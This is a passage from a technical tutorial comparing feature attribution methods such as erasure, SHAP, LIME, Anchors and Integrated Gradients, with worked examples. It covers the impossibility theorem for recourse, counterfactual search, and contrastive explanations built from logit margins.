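The most direct perturbation method erases one feature at a time. Researchers also call it leave-one-out or, for patches of a picture, occlusion:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. The user decides what counts as a feature and what replaces an erased one. Erasing single pixels can give very different results from erasing whole patches. In our example, replacing either feature with its baseline value of 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0, so the scores are (6, 6).

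These scores add up to 12 because each includes the whole joint effect of the two features. Each score accurately measures what the output would lose without that feature alone. When features can substitute for each other, the scores add up to less than the joint effect. Suppose a bank's model adds 6 points if an applicant has savings, a guarantor or both. For an applicant with both, erasing either one changes nothing, so both scores are 0 although the two features together account for 6 points.

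You et al. treat erasure as the benchmark that LRP should approximate, because erasure depends only on what the model outputs. In their tests on the language model BERT, CP-LRP came closer to erasure than AttnLRP. This makes CP-LRP preferable for estimating the effect of erasing one input at a time, but erasure scores would be a poor target for dividing the output among the inputs.

### SHAP

SHAP avoids counting the joint effect twice by averaging over different sets of features. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), took its game-theory formula from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who had used it to divide a payoff among players:

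$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ if we add the features in random order.

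Two features can be added in two orders. In either order, the output stays at 0 after the first feature is added and rises to 6 after the second. Each feature therefore contributes 0 in one order and 6 in the other, so averaging gives scores of (3, 3). These orders correspond to the two paths along the edges described under Integrated Gradients. SHAP with a single baseline averages the contributions over these two paths, while Integrated Gradients integrates along the diagonal.

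Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree for the product, but they can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1, 0), because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. SHAP gives (½, ½), because the output stays at 0 until both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

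Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given $v$, only the Shapley formula satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the output minus its starting value, missing features must score 0, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be missing, and different definitions of $v$ give different scores.

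### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, the best-known surrogate method, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It runs the model on altered inputs and looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ describes it as a list of on/off switches, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The standard procedure has five steps:

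1. Divide the input into parts that people can understand, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and give each part a switch.
2. Switch off random selections of parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each altered input and record the probability of the class of interest.
4. Give more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, using $\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
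5. Select a fixed number of parts and fit a linear formula to them. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

The user chooses the parts, how to switch them off, the number of samples, the distance and width, and the number of parts in the explanation. The scores also depend on whether the user explains a probability or a logit. Softmax probabilities depend on all the logits, so a word can get a high score for "spider" just because it lowers the logit for "beetle".

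For $x_1 x_2$ there are only four on/off inputs. If we give them equal weight, the best linear formula has coefficients of 3 and 3 and an intercept of −1.5:

| Features switched on | Output of $x_1 x_2$ | Output of the linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 6 | 4.5 |

Each score in (3, 3) is the average increase in output when that feature is on rather than off. The formula is wrong by 1.5 at all four inputs, including the one it is supposed to explain, because a sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce a product.

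LIME normally uses unequal weights. If an input with one feature off has a weight of ½ and the input with both off has a weight of ¼, the scores become (4, 4). As the weights fall off more steeply, inputs with both features off stop influencing the fit, and the scores approach (6, 6), the result of erasing one feature. A narrow neighbourhood gives the effect of a feature when the rest of the input is intact, while a wide one also averages over cases where other features are missing.

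We could also vary the feature values instead of switching features on and off. If we nudge $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently and symmetrically around (2, 3), a linear fit to enough samples gives coefficients of 3 and 2, the same as the gradient. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* that such a coefficient is the change in the output per unit of the feature, with the other features held constant. For an on/off feature, one unit is the whole step from absent to present. Linear surrogates can therefore reproduce the gradient, erasure or SHAP scores for this function, depending on the neighbourhood.

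Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights always produce SHAP scores, and their method, Kernel SHAP, uses them. LIME's own weights aren't guaranteed to produce SHAP scores. Kernel SHAP's weights force the formula to match the model exactly when all features are on and when all are off. In our example, the intercept must be 0 and the scores must add up to 6, and the scores that best fit the two remaining inputs are (3, 3).

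The choice of parts limits what a surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches on and off can't reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. They suggest reporting how well the formula fits the samples, so users can tell when it is unreliable.

### Local rules and trees

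The surrogate can be a small decision tree instead of a linear formula. A tree that splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$ reproduces all four outputs in the table exactly. It gives the rule "if both features are on, the output is 6", which describes the interaction that the linear scores do not show. But the tree does not divide the 6 between the two features.

Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, give an example of a rule: a person with no more than a college education gets the prediction "earns at most 50k". Anchors looks for conditions $A$ that keep the prediction the same with high probability:

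$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The user sets the tolerance $\delta$ and decides how to generate the altered inputs $z$. In our example, suppose each feature is on half the time. The condition "$x_1$ is on" preserves the output of 6 in only half the cases, so it isn't enough, while "$x_1$ and $x_2$ are on" always preserves it. If $x_2$ were on 99% of the time, "$x_1$ is on" would pass with a tolerance of 5%. The rule would leave out $x_2$ because it is rarely off, although the output depends on it just as much. LORE gets its rules from a small tree fitted to altered inputs, and foil trees use a similar tree to compare two classes.

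### Why none of the scores is wrong

Here are the results for $x_1 x_2$ with the baseline (0, 0):

| Method | Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | How fast does the output rise as this feature increases slightly? |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | How far would the output fall if this feature dropped to 0 and its slope stayed constant? |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 3) | How much of the change comes from this feature if all features move from baseline to input together? |
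| AttnLRP | (3, 3) | How much of the output reaches this feature if products split their relevance equally? |
| Grad-CAM | 12 for their shared position | How strongly do the patterns at this position favour the class, judging by their average slopes? |
| Erasing one feature | (6, 6) | How far does the output fall if only this feature goes back to its baseline value? |
| SHAP | (3, 3) | How much does adding this feature change the output, averaged over all orders? |
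| Linear surrogate with equal weights | (3, 3) | How much higher is the output, on average, when this feature is on? |
| Tree or rule | None | Which features must be on for the output to be 6? |

Every entry is calculated correctly. $x_1$ can score 3 or 6 because the methods measure different things, so the right score to use depends on the question being asked. Stating what share of a logit came from each feature requires scores that satisfy completeness, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP provide. Someone who suspects that the model relies on a particular word can erase it and see how the output changes.

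Gradient times input and erasure measure different things, and their scores match here only because the output is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. For $x_1^2 x_2$, which is 12 at the same input, gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of 24, while erasing $x_1$ lowers the output by 12.

### How the baseline and the way of removing features change the question

The gradient is the same for every baseline. For the methods that use one, moving the baseline can even reverse the sign of a score:

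| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated Gradients and SHAP | Erasing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (3, 3) | (6, 6) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 3) | (3, 4) |
| (4, 0) | 0 | (−3, 9) | (−6, 6) |

With a baseline of (4, 0), $x_1$ gets a negative score because its value is lower in the input than in the baseline, which held the output down. Increasing $x_1$ from its present value would still raise the output. If we average the scores over two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (4, 0), Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give (0, 6). Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 would lift the output from 6 to 9, so a user would be wrong to conclude from its score of 0 that $x_1$ makes no difference. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) warn that, for methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive score doesn't imply that increasing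 the feature raises the output, and a score of 0 doesn't imply that changing the feature has no effect.

Researchers have not agreed on a baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and for which the model's output is close to 0, such as a black picture. A low output is not enough on its own, because someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was 0, and traces of those changes could then appear in the attribution. Sarpong and Commey reject the black picture and prefer a blurred or average one. Their objection is strong when dark areas matter, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores exactly 0, including those in the body of a black spider. With a blurred baseline, the scores instead show what the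 sharp detail adds to the blurred shapes.

LRP has no setting for a baseline, but it still uses one implicitly. Lundberg and Lee point out that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, when all the reference values are zero.

Perturbation methods face a further problem when features are related. Suppose a model outputs a person's income, $x_1$, and ignores their spending, $x_2$. The data consist of two equally common records, (0, 0) and (2, 3). We want to explain the output of 2 for the second record, compared with the average output of 1. SHAP can treat a feature as missing in two ways:

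- It can fill in values from random records, regardless of the features that are present. The scores are then (1, 0), and spending gets nothing because the model doesn't use it.
- It can fill in only values that fit the features that are present. Spending of 3 then reveals an income of 2, so spending is as informative as income and the scores are (½, ½).

Sarpong and Commey call the definitions behind these results interventional and conditional. The interventional version describes what the model uses, so it suits debugging, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as an income of 0 with spending of 3. The conditional version avoids these combinations but can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional one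 for managing financial risk. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but their practical approximations assume that features are independent, which makes the calculation interventional.

Erasure involves the same decision. If we explain $x_1 x_2$ with these two records as the data and replace an erased feature only with values consistent with the other feature, erasing $x_1$ has no effect, because $x_2 = 3$ implies $x_1 = 2$. Erasing $x_2$ has no effect either, so both scores drop from 6 to 0.

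### Cost and access

In practice, the choice often depends on how many features there are and whether the user can see inside the model.

| Method | Access needed | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| LRP, AttnLRP | Every operation in the network | One forward pass and one modified backward pass |
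| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and its gradients | One forward pass and one partial backward pass |
| Erasing one feature | Outputs only | One run per feature, plus one for the original input |
| Exact SHAP | Outputs only | Up to $2^d$ runs for $d$ features and one baseline |
| Kernel SHAP, LIME | Outputs only | One run per sample for LIME; for Kernel SHAP, one per sample and baseline |
| Anchors | Outputs only | Many runs, as the method tests candidate rules |

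Exact SHAP needs 1,024 model runs for 10 features and more than a million for 20. Sampling makes larger inputs feasible, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even a single order takes about 10,000 runs. Grouping pixels into patches requires fewer runs, but gives scores for patches rather than individual pixels. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact scores quickly, but it needs access to the trees.

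LIME's running time depends mainly on the speed of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

Methods that need only one backward pass are better suited to long prompts. In one of the benchmarks that Tan and colleagues studied, the inputs averaged 12,374 tokens (words and pieces of words). Erasing each token separately would take more than 12,000 runs of the model per explanation. AttnLRP scores every token in one backward pass, but it needs a rule for every operation in the model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates much of this work by using the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. Its program attaches extra information to each operation in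 the record and passes relevance back from an operation once it has received all its shares. Users no longer have to rewrite LRP for every new architecture, but they still need the model itself. People who can only send inputs to a company's server and read the outputs have to use erasure, SHAP or a surrogate, and if the server returns only a label, they can't measure how far a logit or probability moved.

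## Requests about changing the input or the outcome

Questions such as "what if I requested a smaller loan?" and "what would I have to change to get approval?" are about an altered input, which attribution scores don't cover. People use the scores to answer them anyway because a signed score looks like advice. For example, a score of −4 for "existing debt" seems to imply that paying off some debt would help. This inference is often correct, which makes the exceptions harder to notice.

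In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Four of them took the sign and size of a feature's SHAP score as a guide to which way the applicant should change that feature. The participants mostly understood what each explanation contained, but when they wanted something it did not contain, they made up a plausible rule for working out the answer and did not notice that the information was missing. Specialists make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey found published papers claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.

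Even in a linear model, a feature's SHAP score doesn't measure how much the output would change if the feature were raised by one unit. For $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the SHAP score of $x_1$ is 6, but raising $x_1$ by one unit adds only 3 to the output. If the baseline value of $x_1$ were also 2, its score would be 0, and raising it by one unit would still add 3. This is because the score in a linear model is the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. In a nonlinear model, the sign of the score can also be the opposite of the effect of raising the feature.

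### Same score, opposite answers

For example, suppose a model $f$ has only one feature, $x$, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and erasure all give $x$ the same score, $f(1) - f(0)$, because no other feature contributes to the change in output.

| Model | Score of $x$ | Slope at $x = 1$ | Output when $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | +1 | +1 | Rises from 1 to 1.1 |
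| $3x - 2x^2$ | +1 | −1 | Falls from 1 to 0.88 |
| 0 (ignores $x$) | 0 | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| $x - x^2$ | 0 | −1 | Falls from 0 to −0.11 |

The models $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ have the same output and the same score at $x = 1$, but raising $x$ from there increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. The output of $3x - 2x^2$ peaks at 1.125 when $x = 0.75$ and then falls. The score shows only that the output is higher at $x = 1$ than at $x = 0$.

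We can produce any slope we like without changing the score, by adding a multiple of $x(1 - x)$, which is 0 at both the baseline and the input:

$$f(x) = x + c\,x(1 - x)$$

The score is 1 for every value of $c$, while the slope at $x = 1$ is $1 - c$. Setting $c = 2$ gives $3x - 2x^2$.

The score equals the drop in output from returning $x$ to 0, so a reader can use it to answer that one "what if" question. When features interact, as in the earlier product example, only erasure scores still equal this drop.

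### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem affects a large group of attribution methods. They treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether stating a slightly higher income would raise her score. She doesn't know the model's formula, but she knows what kind of model it is, such as a neural network. One hypothesis is that the model is among those of that kind that would raise her score, and the other is that it is among those that would not. She looks at the attributions and answers "yes" or "no" using a rule that may be partly random.

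We judge her rule by its sensitivity, the probability that she says "yes" when the answer is yes, and its specificity, the probability that she says "no" when the answer is no. Since she doesn't know which model she faces, each is the worst-case value among the models that fit the hypothesis. Somebody who ignores the scores and says "yes" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. When someone guesses, sensitivity and specificity always sum to 1, so a useful rule must have a sum above 1.

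The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Here "linear" concerns models without feature interactions, whose output is a sum of separate functions of single features:

$$f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

For such a model, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function $f_j$ were the whole model. This is not the same as being linear in the output, which means that attributing the difference between two outputs gives the difference between their attributions. Completeness and linearity together fix the score of every feature in a model without interactions:

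$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

The last term is the average of $f_j$ over the baseline values. With a single baseline, it is $f_j$ at that value, as in the one-feature examples.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour farther away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
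- The baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. If the applicant wants to know about incomes within 5% of her own, a baseline income of 0 or a sample of all applicants meets this condition.

Now take two models that give the applicant the same output but disagree about her question. Near her income, the output of one rises and the output of the other falls. If their scores differ, we can bend the second model at incomes far from hers. This moves its baseline average up or down until the scores match, and leaves its behaviour near her income unchanged. She then sees the same output and the same scores from both models, so she must say "yes" with the same probability $p$ in both cases. She is right about the first model with probability $p$ and right about the second with probability $1 - p$. Her worst cases can be no better than these, so

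$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq p + (1 - p) = 1$$

Neither a better rule nor more exact scores would help her, because the two models have identical scores. The argument also applies to a user who wants to know whether a model depends on a feature it should ignore, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. For example, $x$ has a score of 0 for both of the last two models in the table, but only one of them ignores it.

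The theorem shows that every rule for interpreting the scores does no better than guessing in the worst case, but not how often the scores mislead people about models in actual use.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on ordinary neural networks. They trained ten networks for each dataset and used 20 examples to compare the behavior inferred from the attribution scores with the networks' actual behavior when the features changed. The tasks were recourse, where a person wants to know which change would improve the outcome, and detecting features that the model should ignore.

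They reported the results as ROC curves. Suppose a user says "yes" whenever a score exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. An ROC curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of false cases that raise an alarm, for every cut-off. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and a good method's curve lies well above it.

In some of the tests, gradients and LIME did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In others, every method stayed near the diagonal. The failures therefore also occur with functions that weren't designed to cause them. But the results don't support a general switch to gradients or LIME, because a method that the theorem doesn't cover may still fail.

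### A task on which LIME helped

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, found a "what if" task on which LIME clearly beat SHAP. They asked whether a model's output would rise if the second of two features increased. Every question involved a different model, which they had trained on a saddle-shaped function such as

$$y = (x_1 - a)^2 - (x_2 - b)^2 + 30$$

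with $a$ and $b$ drawn at random between 10 and 15. Along $x_2$, this function has a peak at $b$. In about half the cases they turned the saddle upside down, so that the peak became a valley. The input and the prediction alone give few clues to the answer.

Chen and colleagues first trained simulated users, machine-learning models that learned to answer the question from the input, the prediction and the explanation. They then put the questions to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 20 people for each type of explanation. Each person practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered 15 more without it.

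| Explanation | Accuracy of simulated users | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% to 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% to 64.9% | 41.4% |
| None | 52.1% to 60.3% | 48.6% |

The ranges cover simulated users given 4 to 1,000 practice examples. With LIME, 4 examples were enough for 92.9% accuracy. With SHAP, even 1,000 examples raised accuracy only slightly above the level without an explanation. People did significantly better with LIME than with the other explanations, although their LIME results varied widely because only some learned to use it. Those who saw SHAP scores did no better than guessing.

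The shape of the function explains the gap. If the background data cover $x_2$ evenly from $b - 5$ to $b + 5$, and the model has learned the function well, the SHAP score of $x_2$ is

$$\phi_2 = \frac{25}{3} - (x_2 - b)^2$$

The score is about 7.3 both one unit below the peak and one unit above it, but increasing $x_2$ raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. A straight line fitted to nearby points has a slope of about +2 below the peak and −2 above it, so the sign of the slope indicates whether increasing $x_2$ raises or lowers the output.

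This task suits LIME unusually well because the functions are smooth and free of noise, there are only two features, and the question concerns the area around the input. The order reversed when Chen and colleagues asked people to detect whether a model's training data contained missing values that had been replaced with the average. People were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME. An overall ranking of the two methods would hide this reversal.

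### Small changes and simple models

The impossibility theorem depends on allowing almost any model and on asking about changes of a fixed size. Relaxing either condition gives the scores more to say. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients do give the right direction for small enough changes. How small depends on how sharply the model curves. For $3x - 2x^2$, the slope at $x = 1$ is −1, and the slope changes by 4 per unit of $x$. Someone who knows only this slope, and that it never changes faster than 4 per unit, can work out that raising $x$ by $h$ changes the output by at most

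$$-h + 2h^2$$

This is negative for any increase smaller than ½, so the output is certain to fall.

Under the same limit on curvature, a large enough attribution score determines the sign of the slope. When the input is one unit from the baseline, the slope can differ from the score by at most half the limit, and half the limit here is 2. With a score of +1, the slope could therefore be positive or negative, but a score of +3 would guarantee a slope of at least +1.

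Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a general theory in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models that fit the user's background knowledge and the prediction, then remove those that would produce a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can label a random sample of other inputs in fewer ways than the original set could. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable models in general but informative when the slopes and curvature are small.

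Günther and colleagues' results also apply to counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual from an ordinary search, which may not be the nearest one, shows the model's output for that altered input. If the model can be any differentiable function, the counterfactual reveals nothing about the output for other inputs. An applicant who learns that an income of 40,000 would get her approved can't conclude that 41,000 would too. She could draw conclusions about nearby incomes if she knew how fast the model's output can change. Günther and colleagues suggest giving users information about a model's stability along with the explanation. The bank would have to provide this information, because the applicant can't work it out from the scores.

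### Running the model on the altered input

Someone with access to the model can avoid these difficulties by changing the input and running the model again. If the applicant wants to know what would happen with a loan of 8,000 instead of 10,000, one extra run gives the exact answer for that change. It takes less work than any of the attribution methods and needs no assumptions about the model's shape.

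The user can cover a range of values by drawing an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots the output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For $3x - 2x^2$, the curve would rise to a peak at $x = 0.75$ and then fall. People can also misread these curves. Some of the participants whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed used them to judge which features mattered most for the prediction, which SHAP scores show better. Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct mistakes they had already made. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation doesn't support a user's conclusion, says why, and provides an explanation that does answer the user's question. In a study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognize unsupported conclusions from both feature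 attributions and ICE curves.

Questions about many possible changes at once take more runs to answer. Suppose the applicant wants to know what share of small changes to her application would lead to approval. She can generate altered applications at random, run the model on each and count the approvals. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 18,400 runs are enough to get within one percentage point of the true share with 95% confidence, however complex the model is. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for direct querying, which takes about 20,000 runs in their example. Direct querying needs far more runs than Integrated Gradients, but it answers her question.

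The applicant still has to change related inputs together. A smaller loan also means smaller monthly payments, so if the model uses both figures, changing only one tests an application that nobody would submit. The result also shows only how the model responds to the inputs she specified. If she takes a second job to raise her income, other facts about her may change too, and the model will respond to all of them.

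### Using scores to search for a counterfactual

"What would have to change?" is harder to answer than "what if?" because the person asking hasn't said which change to test. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2020) look for a set of features whose change alters the decision, where changing only some of them would not. They show that a feature can have a large attribution score without affecting the decision, so picking the features with the highest scores is not enough.

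Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts a user's gender from the films they have watched. For one user who had watched 34 films, the smallest set whose removal changed the prediction contained six. There are nearly 1.7 million combinations of up to six films out of 34, and the full search took almost two hours. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory.

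Ramon and colleagues compared three shortcuts. SEDC, an earlier method by Martens and Provost, doesn't use attribution scores. It removes each feature on its own and runs the model. If no single removal changes the label, it keeps the one that moved the output furthest towards the other class, tries removing each remaining feature along with it, and repeats this until the label changes. For the user with 34 films, building a set of six one film at a time would take about 190 runs.

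LIME-C and SHAP-C rank the features by their LIME or SHAP scores, remove the top one and run the model. If the label stays the same, they remove the second as well, then the third, until the label changes or they have removed 30 features. They use the scores only to order the removals, and they run the model to check whether the label has changed.

The researchers tested the three methods on 13 datasets, with one linear and one nonlinear model for each:

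| Method | Predictions explained, linear models | Predictions explained, nonlinear models | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 99.0% | 88.5% | 0 to 212 seconds |
| LIME-C | 98.5% | 91.8% | 0 to 9 seconds |
| SHAP-C | 97.2% | 89.3% | 0 to 9 seconds |

SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median time below one second on every dataset, but it slowed down when it had to remove many features. It also had trouble with some nonlinear models in which no single removal had any effect. This happens when features can substitute for each other, like the savings and the guarantor in the earlier loan example. SEDC then has to continue from a randomly chosen feature. But SHAP gives the savings and the guarantor 3 points each, so SHAP-C would put both near the top of its list.

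SHAP-C explained only 75% of the nonlinear model's predictions on a set of fraud data. For cases with more than 12 active features, all its estimated scores were 0, so it had no ranking to follow. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 solved the problem.

The rankings were much better than chance when there were many features. On data from a dating site, where users had more than 200 active features on average, LIME-C and SHAP-C typically had to remove three features to change the linear model's prediction, while a partly random search removed 29. When users had only two or three active features, random removal did about as well. For pictures, starting from scores can be slow. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) reports that SEDC took 2.79 seconds on average to explain a picture of a cat, while computing scores took 26.13 seconds for LIME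 and 34.76 for SHAP.

All three methods only remove things, which makes sense for films or words but not for an applicant's age or income. Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, proposed a way to choose new values. The user names the desired class, and the program computes SHAP scores for that class. It selects the features with negative scores and replaces their values with those of similar examples from the training data. It then runs the classifier on each altered input and keeps only those that get the desired label. In one of Rathi's examples, a classifier assigns an iris with petals 1.4 cm long to one species, and the user asks why it didn't choose another. The program leaves the other measurements alone and finds that petal lengths from 3.0 to 4.0 cm would give the other label. (The published list also includes the unaltered flower, apparently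 by mistake.)

Running the classifier on every candidate prevents false answers, but it can't find changes that the search never tried. In the $3x - 2x^2$ example, $x$ has a score of +1, so a program that changes only features with negative scores would leave it alone. Yet lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.75 would raise the output from 1 to 1.125. Such a search can therefore miss a suitable change entirely or return a larger change than necessary. Testing some features with positive scores is therefore worthwhile, as is trying to undo each change in turn.

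For text, a language model can write the altered version, using attribution scores to find the words that matter. In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) reported that more faithful scores were associated with better counterfactuals. However, the scores explained BERT's predictions, while the language model that wrote each final counterfactual also judged whether its label had changed, so it is hard to tell how much the scores helped to change BERT's predictions.

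*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) checks every candidate rewrite on the model being explained. If the label has not changed, it gives the language model feedback and has it try again. In a test on news articles, an existing method that asks for only one rewrite changed the label in 30.8% of cases, and repeated attempts without feedback changed it in 74.2%. Pointing the language model to the words with the highest SHAP scores raised this to 80.2%, but pointing it to random words achieved 79.4%. The researchers suspect that the language model often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing only the words it was pointed to. Across their tests, using the most important words instead of the least important ones raised the success rate by only about 1% on average but reduced the number of edits by 11%.

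## Building a contrastive explanation by subtracting attribution scores

An applicant who asks why a bank's model declined her application rather than referring it to staff wants a comparison of two outputs for the same input. We can build this comparison from attribution scores in two ways. We can attribute the margin, which is the logit of the fact (decline) minus the logit of the foil (refer), or we can attribute each logit separately and subtract the foil's scores from the fact's. Many methods give identical results either way.

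### One application, two foils

Suppose the model uses income, missed payments and account age to decide whether to decline, refer or approve an application. All three logits are 0 at the baseline and the attribution method satisfies completeness, so the scores for each class add up to its logit:

| Class | Income | Missed payments | Account age | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | −0.2 | +3.0 | +1.2 | 4.0 |
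| Refer | −0.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| Approve | +0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The model declines the application. The main answer to "why decline?" is missed payments, which contribute 3.0 of the 4.0 points. Subtracting one row from another answers the two contrastive questions:

| Contrast | Income | Missed payments | Account age | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline rather than refer | −0.1 | +0.2 | +1.8 | 1.9 |
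| Decline rather than approve | −0.7 | +5.5 | +0.7 | 5.5 |

Missed payments raise the logit for "refer" almost as much as the logit for "decline", so they hardly affect the choice between the two. Account age contributes 1.8 of the 1.9 points separating them. When the foil is "approve", income and account age cancel each other out, and missed payments account for the whole margin. An applicant who had hoped to talk to a member of staff therefore needs a different answer from one who had expected a loan, even if their applications are identical.

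These scores still don't show what would change the decision. If the model adds up separate contributions from the three features, returning account age to its baseline value would cut the margin over "refer" from 1.9 to 0.1, and the model would still decline. Returning missed payments to their baseline value would leave "decline" and "approve" tied at 1.0.

### Why logits suit the calculation

The softmax formula divides every class's term by the same total. That total cancels when we divide one probability by another, so the margin is the logarithm of the probability ratio:

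$$\log \frac{p_P}{p_Q} = \log \frac{e^{z_P}}{e^{z_Q}} = z_P - z_Q$$

In the example, the probabilities of "decline" and "refer" are about 87% and 13%, a ratio of 6.7, or $e^{1.9}$. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each score in the contrast corresponds to a factor in this ratio. Account age multiplies the ratio by about 6, missed payments by 1.2 and income by 0.9. A margin of 1 means the fact is about 2.7 times as probable as the foil. In their study of language model errors, Tan and colleagues analysed only cases with a margin above 1, partly because running a model at lower numerical precision can shift the difference between two logits by about 0.5.

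People who can see a model's probabilities but not its logits can also use the formula to compute the margin from the ratio of two probabilities. Subtracting the probabilities would be a mistake, because the result depends on classes that the user did not ask about. If the logit for "approve" rose to 4.0, the gap between the probabilities of "decline" and "refer" would shrink from 74 to 40 percentage points, even though "decline" would still be 6.7 times as probable as "refer".

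Attributing the margin also removes a weakness of single-logit attributions. As *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out, we can add any function of the input to all the logits without changing the softmax probabilities. The gradient of each logit can change arbitrarily, but the model's predictions stay the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier. The modification adds up the activations at one corner position of the network's last pooling layer, multiplies the sum by a constant and adds the result to every logit. Every logit then depends strongly on that corner, but no probability changes. An attribution of the margin is immune to this because the added function cancels:

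$$(z_P + g) - (z_Q + g) = z_P - z_Q$$

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compares single-logit gradients with gradients of the probabilities, which are also immune. But the probability of P depends on every logit, so its gradient combines the comparison between P and Q with comparisons between P and every other class. The margin is the better choice when the user has named one foil.

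### Contrastive gradients and erasure

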